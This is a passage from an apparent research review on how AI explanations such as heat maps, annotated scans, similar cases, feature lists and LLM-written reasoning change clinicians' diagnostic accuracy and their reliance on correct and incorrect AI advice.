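Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

To apply this to interfaces A and B, suppose that 80 of the 120 disagreements concern well-exposed films, where the AI is right 72 times. The other 40 concern dark films, where it is right only 8 times. The ideal radiologist follows the AI on the well-exposed films and her own judgement on the dark ones. She is right in 104 of the disagreements, and in 344 of the 400 decisions overall. The baseline is 320, so the largest possible gain is 24 correct decisions, and neither interface achieves any of it.

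Interfaces A and B fall short of the ideal for different reasons. With B, radiologists follow the AI in 80 of the 120 disagreements, exactly as often as the ideal radiologist, so the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. With A, they follow it in only 56. An ideal radiologist who followed the AI that rarely would be right about 325 times, so four-fifths of A's shortfall is reliance loss. The designer of A could start by telling radiologists how accurate the AI is on well-exposed films, while the designer of B needs to add a warning on dark ones. RAIR and RSR alone would not have distinguished these two problems.

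One weakness of the method is that the benchmark depends on what the analyst thinks a radiologist could have known. An analyst who overlooked film exposure, and had no other clue to use, would conclude that no policy could do better than always following the AI. The method also needs the participants' first answers, so the earlier objection applies here too. Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation cannot raise the benchmark, because it is calculated from the case and the AI's output and so gives a perfect reasoner no new information. Under that assumption, an explanation feature is useful only if it brings real clinicians closer to the benchmark.

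### Weighting errors by harm

Missing a pneumothorax and diagnosing one that isn't there do not harm patients equally, so two interfaces, A and B, can lead to 80 errors each and still differ in the harm they cause. In 40 of those cases, the radiologist and the AI are both wrong, and these cases are the same for A and B. The other 40 are either harmful reversals, where the radiologist switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, or radiologists' own errors that remain even though the AI was right. The harm from these 40 depends on how many errors of each kind are missed pneumothoraces.

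The table counts a miss as five times as harmful as a false alarm and covers two scenarios. The first assumes that three-quarters of the AI's errors are false alarms and three-quarters of the radiologists' own errors are misses. The second assumes that three-quarters of the AI's errors are misses and three-quarters of the radiologists' are false alarms. Both assume that the same proportions hold among the errors that remain.

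| Typical errors | Interface | Misses | False diagnoses | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises false alarms; radiologists miss disease | A | 26 | 14 | 144 |
| | B | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| AI misses disease; radiologists raise false alarms | A | 14 | 26 | 96 |
| | B | 20 | 20 | 120 |

In the first situation, B is preferable because it corrects more of the misses that radiologists would make alone, even though it causes more harmful reversals. In the second, A is preferable because it makes radiologists less likely to miss disease when the AI has missed it. If false diagnoses were the more harmful error, as they might be where a positive result leads straight to major surgery, both preferences would reverse. If the two errors were equally harmful, A and B would tie.

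Some people would also penalise a harmful reversal more than an identical error that the clinician made unaided. Schemmer and colleagues note that it matters ethically whether the AI led the clinician to abandon a right answer or she would have been wrong anyway. The harm to the patient is the same either way, but a hospital may feel more responsible for harm that its software introduced. In the first situation, B has 24 fewer units of weighted harm than A but 12 more harmful reversals, so a hospital that added a penalty of more than two units to each reversal would prefer A.

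Researchers can base these weights on patient outcomes and on the judgements of patients and clinicians, but experiments on displays cannot determine them. Researchers should fix the weights before they see the results. Publishing the break-even point is also useful because it lets a hospital with different priorities make its own choice.

### System-level outcomes

A system-level outcome is the combined result of the clinician, the AI and the workflow. Each outcome needs a defined numerator, denominator and data source, because an apparent improvement may come only from a change in who was counted. The definitions below use pneumothorax as an example.

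| Outcome | Numerator | Denominator | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | Patients whose film showed a pneumothorax that the signed report did not mention, × 1,000 | All patients examined | Independent second readings; later scans and admissions |
| False diagnoses per 1,000 patients | Patients whose report named a pneumothorax that they did not have, × 1,000 | All patients examined | Follow-up scans; surgical notes |
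| Recalls and extra tests | Patients called back, and further tests ordered, because of a suspected pneumothorax (counted separately) | All patients examined | Appointment and test-ordering systems |
| Time to treatment | Total minutes from film to treatment (with the median and slowest tenth) | Patients treated for a confirmed pneumothorax | Time stamps in imaging and treatment records |
| Overrides of right advice | Right AI outputs that the radiologist rejected | All right AI outputs shown | Software logs matched to confirmed diagnoses |
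| Overrides of wrong advice | Wrong AI outputs that the radiologist rejected | All wrong AI outputs shown | Software logs matched to confirmed diagnoses |
| Gap between patient groups | Missed pneumothoraces in each group | Patients with a pneumothorax in that group; the gap is the difference between the rates | Diagnoses matched to age, sex, ethnicity or other recorded traits |

Overrides of wrong outputs have to be counted separately from overrides of correct ones, because the total means very little. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and radiologists override 100. That 10% override rate could mean that they caught every error, or that they rejected 100 correct outputs and accepted every wrong one.

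Missed diagnoses are the hardest to count. A patient whose pneumothorax is missed usually has no further test, so the miss is found only if she gets worse or somebody reads the film again. Second readings of a random sample avoid this bias but find few misses. If 10,000 films include 40 misses, a sample of 500 will contain about two. Researchers can add the films of patients who had another chest scan within a week, where misses are easier to confirm, provided they follow the same rule for both displays. Otherwise, a display that led to more scans could appear to cause more misses because more of them were found.

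Changing the model can alter differences in diagnosis between patient groups, even when the display stays the same. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research from August 2026 in which a model built under a fairness constraint reduced differences in diagnosis between skin tones. That improvement came from the model, so a researcher measuring an explanation's effect on these differences has to keep the model the same.

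A single feature can improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. Suppose a hospital examines 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a pneumothorax. It adds a heat map to positive findings, and radiologists begin to accept those findings more readily. Missed diagnoses fall from 40 to 32, and treatment starts sooner because radiologists hesitate less. But false diagnoses rise from 60 to 90, and 30 more people have a repeat film or a CT scan they did not need. Leaving aside the benefit of earlier treatment, the heat map reduces harm only if a missed diagnosis is more than 3.75 times as harmful as a false one.

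The heat map may also benefit only some patients. If misses among men fall from 20 to 10 while misses among women rise from 20 to 22, the total still falls from 40 to 32, but the gap between the sexes grows from zero to 12 percentage points.

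## What heat maps, similar cases and feature lists change in clinicians' decisions

Researchers have run experiments on heat maps, similar cases and feature lists. Several of these experiments separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

### Heat maps when the model is bad

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest radiographs, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were. Each clinician diagnosed some patients without AI, some with an ordinary model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in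 any patient aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map whenever the AI gave advice.

| Condition | Accuracy, or change from unaided accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 68.3% to 77.8% |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
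| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be anywhere from removing nearly two-thirds of the harm to adding a quarter to it. Clinicians with heat maps still did much worse than clinicians with no AI, but the experiment gives no sign that the heat maps themselves did damage, even though people often cite it as proof that explanations fail. An ordinary model also makes mistakes, so its two rows don't measure only what happens when the advice is right.

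If the point estimates are accurate, AI without heat maps would stop improving accuracy once about 20% of cases came with biased advice, and AI with heat maps would stop once about 33% did. A hospital rarely knows what share of its cases come with biased advice.

The biased models' heat maps tended to highlight parts of the film that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bone, which shows signs of age. A clinician who understood this could have discounted the advice, but most apparently did not.

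A more recent experiment found the opposite. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in Milan, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade suspicion of breast cancer.

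When radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%) without heat maps and 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them. The least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the recommendation came first, but that comparison is based on two radiologists.

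Heat maps may not do this in a clinic, for two reasons. Every reader used the heat maps last, so some of the improvement may come from having already seen the cases and the AI. More importantly, the researchers altered the recommendation and presumably left the heat map unchanged. A radiologist might then see "suspicious" beside a map that highlighted nothing suspicious. When a real model makes a mistake, the same mistake affects both the advice and the map, so they usually agree.

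The adjusted odds ratio for following the advice was 0.56 (interval 0.44 to 0.71), but the raw counts give 0.38, well outside that interval. Adjusting for differences between readers and cases can change an odds ratio, but seldom this much in a study where every reader saw every case, so the discrepancy also needs an explanation.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people, about 85% of them physicians and the rest medical students. They compared eight displays of chest X-ray advice, including heat maps, boxes around the suspected disease, written reports and combinations of these. Participants saw one right and one wrong diagnosis with each display, and they trusted half of the wrong diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. Participants also rated heat maps lower than no explanation for understandability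 (2.73 against 3.24 out of 5) and speed (2.06 against 2.64).

Each display had only one wrong case, so the heat map may have been shown with a harder film. The ratings are still informative, because the display participants liked best, a box with a written report, did not prevent errors. It scored 4.18 for understandability, but 32% of the resulting diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

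An explanation can also raise clinicians' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy, as in the melanoma study that Gambetti and colleagues coded as positive. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images of skin lesions alone, then with an AI's answer, then with both the answer and an explanation. The explanation named the features that suggested melanoma, such as asymmetry, and marked where they were. Average accuracy across melanomas and harmless moles was about 66% alone, 72% with the answer and 73% with the explanation. Adding the explanation raised confidence by about 12% and trust by about 18%. If confidence also rose on wrong answers, clinicians would be less likely to seek a second opinion when they needed one.

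In a later *Nature Medicine* study of skin disease, which HospiMedica describes, clinicians performed best when they saw the model's prediction without any explanation.

### Annotated scans and the right advice that clinicians ignore

These experiments all focus on clinicians accepting wrong advice. Explanations may help more by persuading clinicians to accept correct advice, and the best evidence for this comes from studies of marks that point to something the clinician can see.

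*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting bleeding inside the skull. The 125 participants, from ten countries, each read 50 head CT scans on three separate occasions, once alone, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

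*The Lancet Digital Health* appears to have published the same trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports figures from that version, in which 50 of the participants were radiologists and the AI was right on 80% of scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right on 80% of scans unaided would then be right on about 88%. Reading time fell by 1.81 seconds, which was not statistically significant.

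The odds ratio of 1.84 compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the effect of the advice itself. The same is true of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in the neurosurgery study. Gaube and colleagues report that the annotations helped, but the odds ratio does not measure how much they added.

Their main conclusion, that under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance, also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the AI is right on 40 scans and wrong on 10, readers have four times as many chances to reject right advice as to accept wrong advice. If they reject 10% of the right advice and accept 30% of the wrong advice, under-reliance leads to four wrong diagnoses and over-reliance to three, even though readers are three times as likely to make a mistake when the AI is wrong.

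That doesn't make the conclusion false, because hospitals also use AI that is usually right. *Calibrating Reliance* reports similar results from simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six areas, including knee MRI and endoscopy. Ignoring right advice was more common and did more damage than following wrong advice. A hospital still has to look separately at the scans where the advice is wrong.

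In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and others found that physicians were most accurate when an AI's advice came with a mark on the film. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment could not test the effect of incorrect advice. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that physicians in internal and emergency medicine improved significantly with the marks. Those physicians have more to gain than radiologists from being told where to look, and probably more to lose if the mark is in the wrong place.

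### Similar cases compared with boxes

In 2022, researchers led from Johns Hopkins University compared marks on the image with similar cases. They gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest radiographs each with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. About half of the physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, which the researchers called a local explanation. The others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's radiograph, with a statement that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers called this a global explanation, and it works like a similar-case display with a single case.

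When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes gave the correct diagnosis in 541 of 583 readings (92.8%), and those shown examples did so in 617 of 723 (85.3%). When the advice was wrong, they were correct in 45 of 191 readings (23.6%) with boxes and 62 of 238 (26.1%) with examples.

The first difference is clear, but the second could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about 11 points worse with boxes to about 6 points better, and the true uncertainty is larger because this calculation treats every reading as independent. The experiment therefore does not show whether boxes are more dangerous than examples when the AI is wrong.

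The study also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so either display might be better or worse than advice alone. The physicians looked at each film before the advice appeared but did not record a diagnosis at that point, so nobody can calculate a RAIR or an RSR, or tell harmful reversals from mistakes the physicians would have made anyway.

The results for individual films are more useful to a designer than the averages. On a film with a broken rib, only 42 of 91 physicians (46%) gave the right diagnosis when the AI correctly reported the fracture and showed them an example of one. When the AI marked the fracture with a box instead, 45 of 70 (64%) did. An example shows what a broken rib looks like, but the physician still has to find the break. On a film with a right-sided pneumothorax, 97% of each group were correct.

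Two films showed a pneumothorax that the AI sometimes mislabelled as pneumonia in the lower lung. Of the 115 physicians who received this wrong advice, with either the box or the example, only 26 gave the correct diagnosis.

Physicians spent less time on advice explained with boxes than on advice explained with examples, about 19 seconds against 23 when the advice was right and 20 against 24 when it was wrong. But the type of explanation had no significant effect on how confident they felt or how useful they found the advice.

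In the simulation, three radiologists made all the explanations by hand and drew more precise boxes when the AI was supposed to be more confident. This is a drawback because real software may draw a precise box in the wrong place or a vague one around the right place.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used a working model that estimates fetal age from ultrasound images and explains its estimate by comparing the images with typical examples. Clinicians' average error fell from over 23 days when they worked alone to about 16 when they saw the model's estimate. Adding the explanation reduced it to about 14, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with the explanation than without it, which the average does not show.

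Ud Din and colleagues report two more results in their review. With the similar-case display designed to counter over-reliance, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the design also made clinicians slow down and reconsider, so the similar cases may not account for the whole gain. In one of the studies where explanations helped only when the model was right, the explanations were typical examples, and they increased confidence even when the model was wrong. This is consistent with clinicians treating a matching example as extra support for the diagnosis, although a system that outputs pneumonia can find a pneumonia case that looks like the patient's film even when the diagnosis is wrong.

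### Feature lists in intensive care

For tables of measurements, the most informative experiments concern drug doses instead of diagnoses. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often need fluids to fill their blood vessels and vasopressors to tighten them. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but researchers usually can't confirm which dose would have been best for a particular patient. They therefore measure how far the advice moved the doctor:

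$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{first dose}}$$

The influence score measures how far a doctor moves toward the advice, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it. A doctor who first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees advice of 300 ml and settles on 200 ml has a score of 0.5.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran and others asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no further information, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with a simple list of the measurements behind it. The AI's recommendation strongly influenced the doses they chose, but adding the list did not increase its influence. Doctors who said they found the explanation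 useful were no more likely to have been influenced by it.

A feature list that doesn't change the average dose could still be valuable if it moved doctors towards safe advice and away from unsafe advice, and the two effects cancelled out. The same group then tested safe and unsafe recommendations separately in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024). They put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician wore eye-tracking glasses, chose a dose, saw the AI's recommendation with four explanations on a large screen, and could then change the dose.

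The explanations were a feature list, examples of patients from the training data, the predicted risk of death, and the AI's estimate of how much better its recommended action was than the alternatives. Hospitals probably wouldn't show all four at once, but each comes from a real method for this kind of AI.

Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (95% interval 861 to 1,063) against 704 (593 to 814) when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. An explanation received an average of 94 fixations (77 to 111) with unsafe advice and 75 (59 to 90) with safe advice, and these intervals overlap. The experiment therefore found no clear sign that physicians turned to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but it was too small to rule this out.

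Physicians may have recognised the danger without an explanation, since an experienced doctor can tell from the number alone that a dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, is absurd. Their final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe advice by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe advice by 0.04, so they did not simply adopt the recommendations. Their final fluid doses were about as far from the unsafe advice (155 ml an hour) as from the safe advice (171 ml an hour). This is less reassuring, but it may only mean that the unsafe fluid advice was less extreme.

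Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful physicians later rated an explanation and how often they had looked at it. Physicians rated the examples from the training data lowest, at 1.4 out of 4. Yet relative to the space each explanation occupied, they looked at these examples most often, nearly twice as often as at the feature list. People also look longer at things they find confusing, so neither the ratings nor the eye movements show whether an explanation helped.

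Feature lists are now part of larger displays. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare with 16 clinicians who judged risks for patients with kidney failure and for women who might give birth early. The system plots the patient's risk over time and lists the measurements that most affect it. Clinicians can open each measurement to see its history or compare it with other patients' measurements. A language model adds a written recommendation.

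Clinicians reported less mental effort with AICare (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more actively, often to challenge the AI, and took slightly longer. Junior clinicians explored less and used the display to organise their analysis. Zhu and colleagues present this as support suited to each group, but it is also a risk, because junior clinicians are the least able to recognise a wrong prediction and checked predictions least.

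With 16 clinicians, a real change in accuracy could have gone undetected. The clinicians used all the parts together, so the result cannot be attributed to the feature list.

In one study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, researchers selected cases that the AI had misclassified, and clinicians accepted its answer in 86% of them. The explanations included SHAP lists, which clinicians preferred in 58% of comparisons. Clinicians deferred strongly to the system, but without the acceptance rate for the same wrong answers with no explanation, we can't tell how much of this was due to the lists.

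### Why explanations help or mislead

An explanation could produce these results by directing where the clinician looks, by making the system seem competent, or by being impossible to check. Each mechanism calls for a different design.

If explanations work by directing attention, a mark should help when it is on the disease and harm when it is elsewhere or missing. The broken rib example fits this well, as does the finding that annotations helped most with brain bleeds that were hard to see. Evidence from mammography supports the prediction of harm. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancers. The radiologists also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

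*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 with cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found about ten of those 14 cancers without AI and five or six with it.

This experiment did not vary the explanation, so the missing mark may not be the cause. Radiologists may have searched less because the AI implied that the breast was clear, and a plain "no cancer" might have had the same effect. Researchers could separate these two possible causes by showing the same negative advice with no mark and with a mark on healthy tissue. Eye movements were not very informative when the AI raised a false alarm. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), fixations were shorter in these cases, but only by 0.02 seconds.

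The second mechanism is that clinicians take the explanation as a sign that the system is competent, whatever the explanation contains. If so, they should accept both right and wrong advice more readily. The Johns Hopkins experiment offers some support. Its researchers measured how quickly a physician's diagnosis moved towards the AI's, which they called simple trust. It was higher with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the measure combines agreement with speed, and a box is quicker to take in than a second radiograph. Both groups also had an explanation, so the result can't show the effect of merely having one.

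The increase in dermatologists' confidence also fits the idea that any explanation makes a system seem competent, but two other results do not. Feature lists did not increase the AI's influence on the 86 intensive care doctors. In the experiment on respiratory failure, the biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have increased the harm if any heat map made a system seem competent, but the estimate was a slight decrease. A direct test would give some clinicians an explanation with no information in it, such as a heat map from another patient's film fitted to the outline of the lungs, and compare them with clinicians who saw only the advice.

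The third mechanism is checking. An explanation can expose an error only if the clinician can compare it with something she knows or sees, with less effort than making the diagnosis herself. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* summarises experiments by Vasconcelos and others in which explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when they were simpler than the task, but left it unchanged when they were as complicated as the task. The participants were not clinicians making diagnoses, but the same principle explains much of the medical evidence.

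A box labeled "bleeding here" is easy to check because the radiologist can look inside it. A heat map over half a lung is harder to check because almost any disease could be underneath. Checking a finding of "no bleeding" means reading the whole scan, since there is no single place to look. With a feature list, the doctor can confirm, for example, that the patient's lactate is 4, but not that a lactate of 4 should raise this patient's risk by 11%.

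Checking probably also explains why the two experiments on bad advice disagreed. In Milan, the altered recommendation probably conflicted with a map from the unaltered model, and radiologists are good at noticing when a patch of breast looks less suspicious than its label. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians had to work out why the model had highlighted bone before they could use the maps. This explanation has not been demonstrated, since the experiments also differed in their readers, images and order of conditions.

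Clinicians may be unable to check some heat maps because the maps contain almost nothing specific to the patient. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a news report in Russian, describes how researchers at IIIT Hyderabad audited four models. On typical chest X-rays, the models' maps located disease no better than a template showing where that disease usually occurs. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, produced maps clearly tied to the patient's own image, but only on atypical cases. The radiologists who assessed 124 of the cases sometimes found a broad map more convincing than its automatic scores suggested, so their approval would not have revealed the problem.

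### What a designer can conclude

Designers have good reason to mark the location of a positive finding that is small but recognisable, such as a broken rib or a thin layer of blood. A tight box or outline is a better choice than a diffuse heat map, because the clinician can see which area the AI has flagged and examine it. The evidence for this is strongest when the AI is right. The mark can't be relied on to protect against wrong advice, since clinicians who saw boxes still gave the wrong diagnosis three times out of four when the AI was wrong.

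Heat maps have weaker support. Adding one to a system that already shows its prediction will most likely change clinicians' accuracy slightly and raise their confidence by more. The Milan result justifies another trial, one that uses the model's own natural mistakes and has half of the readers see the heat maps first. Until someone runs that trial, leaving the heat map out is a reasonable default. The case for leaving it out is stronger for negative findings, for the reasons given in the safety analysis.

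Similar cases are better for showing what a disease looks like than where it is. They take longer to read than a box and were less helpful when the AI was right. A display that retrieves only cases with the AI's diagnosis is one-sided, so a designer who wants clinicians to catch errors should also retrieve the closest case with a different diagnosis for comparison. Whether this reduces harmful reversals is an open question. Because some clinicians did worse with similar cases, a test should report results for each clinician as well as the average.

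Feature lists have the least evidence of changing decisions in either direction. They may be worth including to save effort or to let a doctor notice that the AI used an outdated blood result, which she can check in the record. None of these experiments deliberately included such an error, so a designer who claims that lists let doctors catch one will have to test that. A longer list isn't safer, and it could make junior staff more certain of a wrong answer if they accept it without opening the underlying measurements.

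## What written explanations and citations from language models change

With a feature list, the doctor has to work out why a lactate of 4 matters. A language model can explain why in sentences and cite a supporting guideline. Clinicians may notice mistakes more easily in a sentence than in a bar chart, or they may find the sentence so convincing that they stop looking for mistakes. Three recent experiments measured the effect on clinicians' decisions, but all three have problems that change what designers can conclude from the main results.

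### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnoses, 2,020 in all. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, already an old model when the experiment ran in late 2025, in one of three formats. The plain answer gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis listed five possible diseases, from most to least likely, with a short comment on each. The step-by-step explanation gave the reasoning for a single diagnosis in about 190 words.

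| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91% to 94% | 30% |

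The last two columns contain ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with sound and faulty explanations separately.

Radiologists with step-by-step explanations also did 7.2 points better than those with the plain answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped them recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the steps as with the plain answer.

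Some of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step explanations over plain answers probably came from better advice. Each format needed its own prompt, and the prompts produced different diagnoses. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it explained step by step, on 15 with the plain prompt, and on 13 with the list, counting only the first item. Radiologists who saw right advice gave the right answer about 90% of the time. Those who saw wrong plain advice adopted it about 30% of the time, so they were right at most about 70% of the time. Correcting one wrong piece of advice would therefore add between 1 and 4.5 points to a group's average over 20 cases, which could be more than half of the advantage over the plain answer. The list had three more wrong cases than the step-by-step format, a difference worth 3 to 13.5 points, which could cover the whole 9.7-point gap between them.

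Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem by repeating the comparison on only those cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the steps, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without AI, and the steps no longer had a significant advantage. If there were eight such cases, all four percentages would correspond to whole numbers of readings, and the radiologists with the list would have made only 10 mistakes in 240 readings. GPT-4 was therefore presumably right on all eight. If so, the check suggests that the format matters little when the advice is right, but it doesn't show whether the format matters when the advice is wrong.

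They reply with a regression on all the cases, adjusting for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right. The odds of a correct answer were still 1.7 times as high with the steps as with the plain answer (interval 1.1 to 2.5), and 2.8 times as high as with the list. They add, correctly, that the restricted comparison throws out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, but the groups also received different advice in those cases. The regression handles this by assuming that all wrong diagnoses are equally likely to mislead clinicians, which is a strong assumption when each format produced only four to seven of them. Showing the same diagnosis in every format would have avoided the problem, and a later section covers this design rule.

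Adjusting further for reading time and for the length of the advice and the answers cut the advantage over the plain answer to 2.5 points. This adjustment may remove too much, because an explanation could work partly by making people read for longer.

A hospital choosing a prompt for GPT-4 can use the 12.2-point figure directly, because it would get both the better diagnoses and the steps. For someone who already has the diagnosis and is deciding what to show under it, the benefit of the steps alone could be anywhere from zero to several points.

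The high adherence to wrong lists is more striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people who see several named options tend to think the options are complete, so a radiologist chooses among the five diseases and forgets to consider a sixth. In the paper's example, which fits this explanation, a 59-year-old woman has tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that has been blind for years. The right diagnosis is melanoma of the eye, but GPT-4's list leaves it out and puts "metastatic carcinoma" first. However, metastatic carcinoma is nearly right, and a radiologist may accept a near miss more readily than an absurd answer, whatever the format. The list had seven wrong first items, while the step-by-step explanations had only four wrong diagnoses. If the extra ones were mostly near misses, adherence would rise even if radiologists didn't assume the list was complete.

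Radiologists rated the advice about equally helpful in all the formats, so a survey would have missed these differences.

### The same diagnosis explained to lay people and to physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the skin disease study mentioned earlier, did keep the diagnosis separate from the explanation. The researchers trained their own classifiers on photographs of skin and showed the predictions in four ways: with only a confidence score, with a Grad-CAM heat map, with three similar cases, or with reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

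The 623 lay participants each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. The AI was right on 10 of the 12. The table shows the change in the participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
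| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, describes the published version in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and gives the same changes for written explanations, about 13% and 21%.

The four displays rank in the same order in every column. Displays that moved people further towards right advice also moved them further towards wrong advice, as one would expect if none of the displays helped lay people tell the two apart. Written explanations still gave the best average accuracy because the AI was usually right, so anyone who reported only the average would recommend them. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, they would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time.

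That average also combines two unequal gains. With AI help, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles and 6.1 points overall. Since half of the images were melanomas, accuracy on those rose by only about one point. The AI mostly helped people recognize harmless moles, which is less valuable than catching melanomas.

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, typing in up to three diagnoses from a photograph with no history. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and when it was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, so they catch bad explanations.

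This is hard to reconcile with the physicians' accuracy before they saw any advice, when their first-choice diagnosis was right on only 11.5% of the images.

Physicians who start at 11.5% accuracy also have very little accuracy to lose. About 38 physicians used each display, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, so physicians made at most about 96 decisions with wrong advice per display. If they did as well on these images as on the rest, they initially had 11 of them right. The lay people who read written explanations lost 21 points from a starting accuracy of about 70%, or three in ten of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same share, they would have lost three or four right answers per display, which a study of this size would be very unlikely to detect.

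Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces her own wrong answer with a different wrong answer from the AI. This is also over-reliance, and with a starting accuracy this low, it would be the most common form. Xu and colleagues recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice, so they could count how many switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis. That count would test their claim much better than the change in accuracy does.

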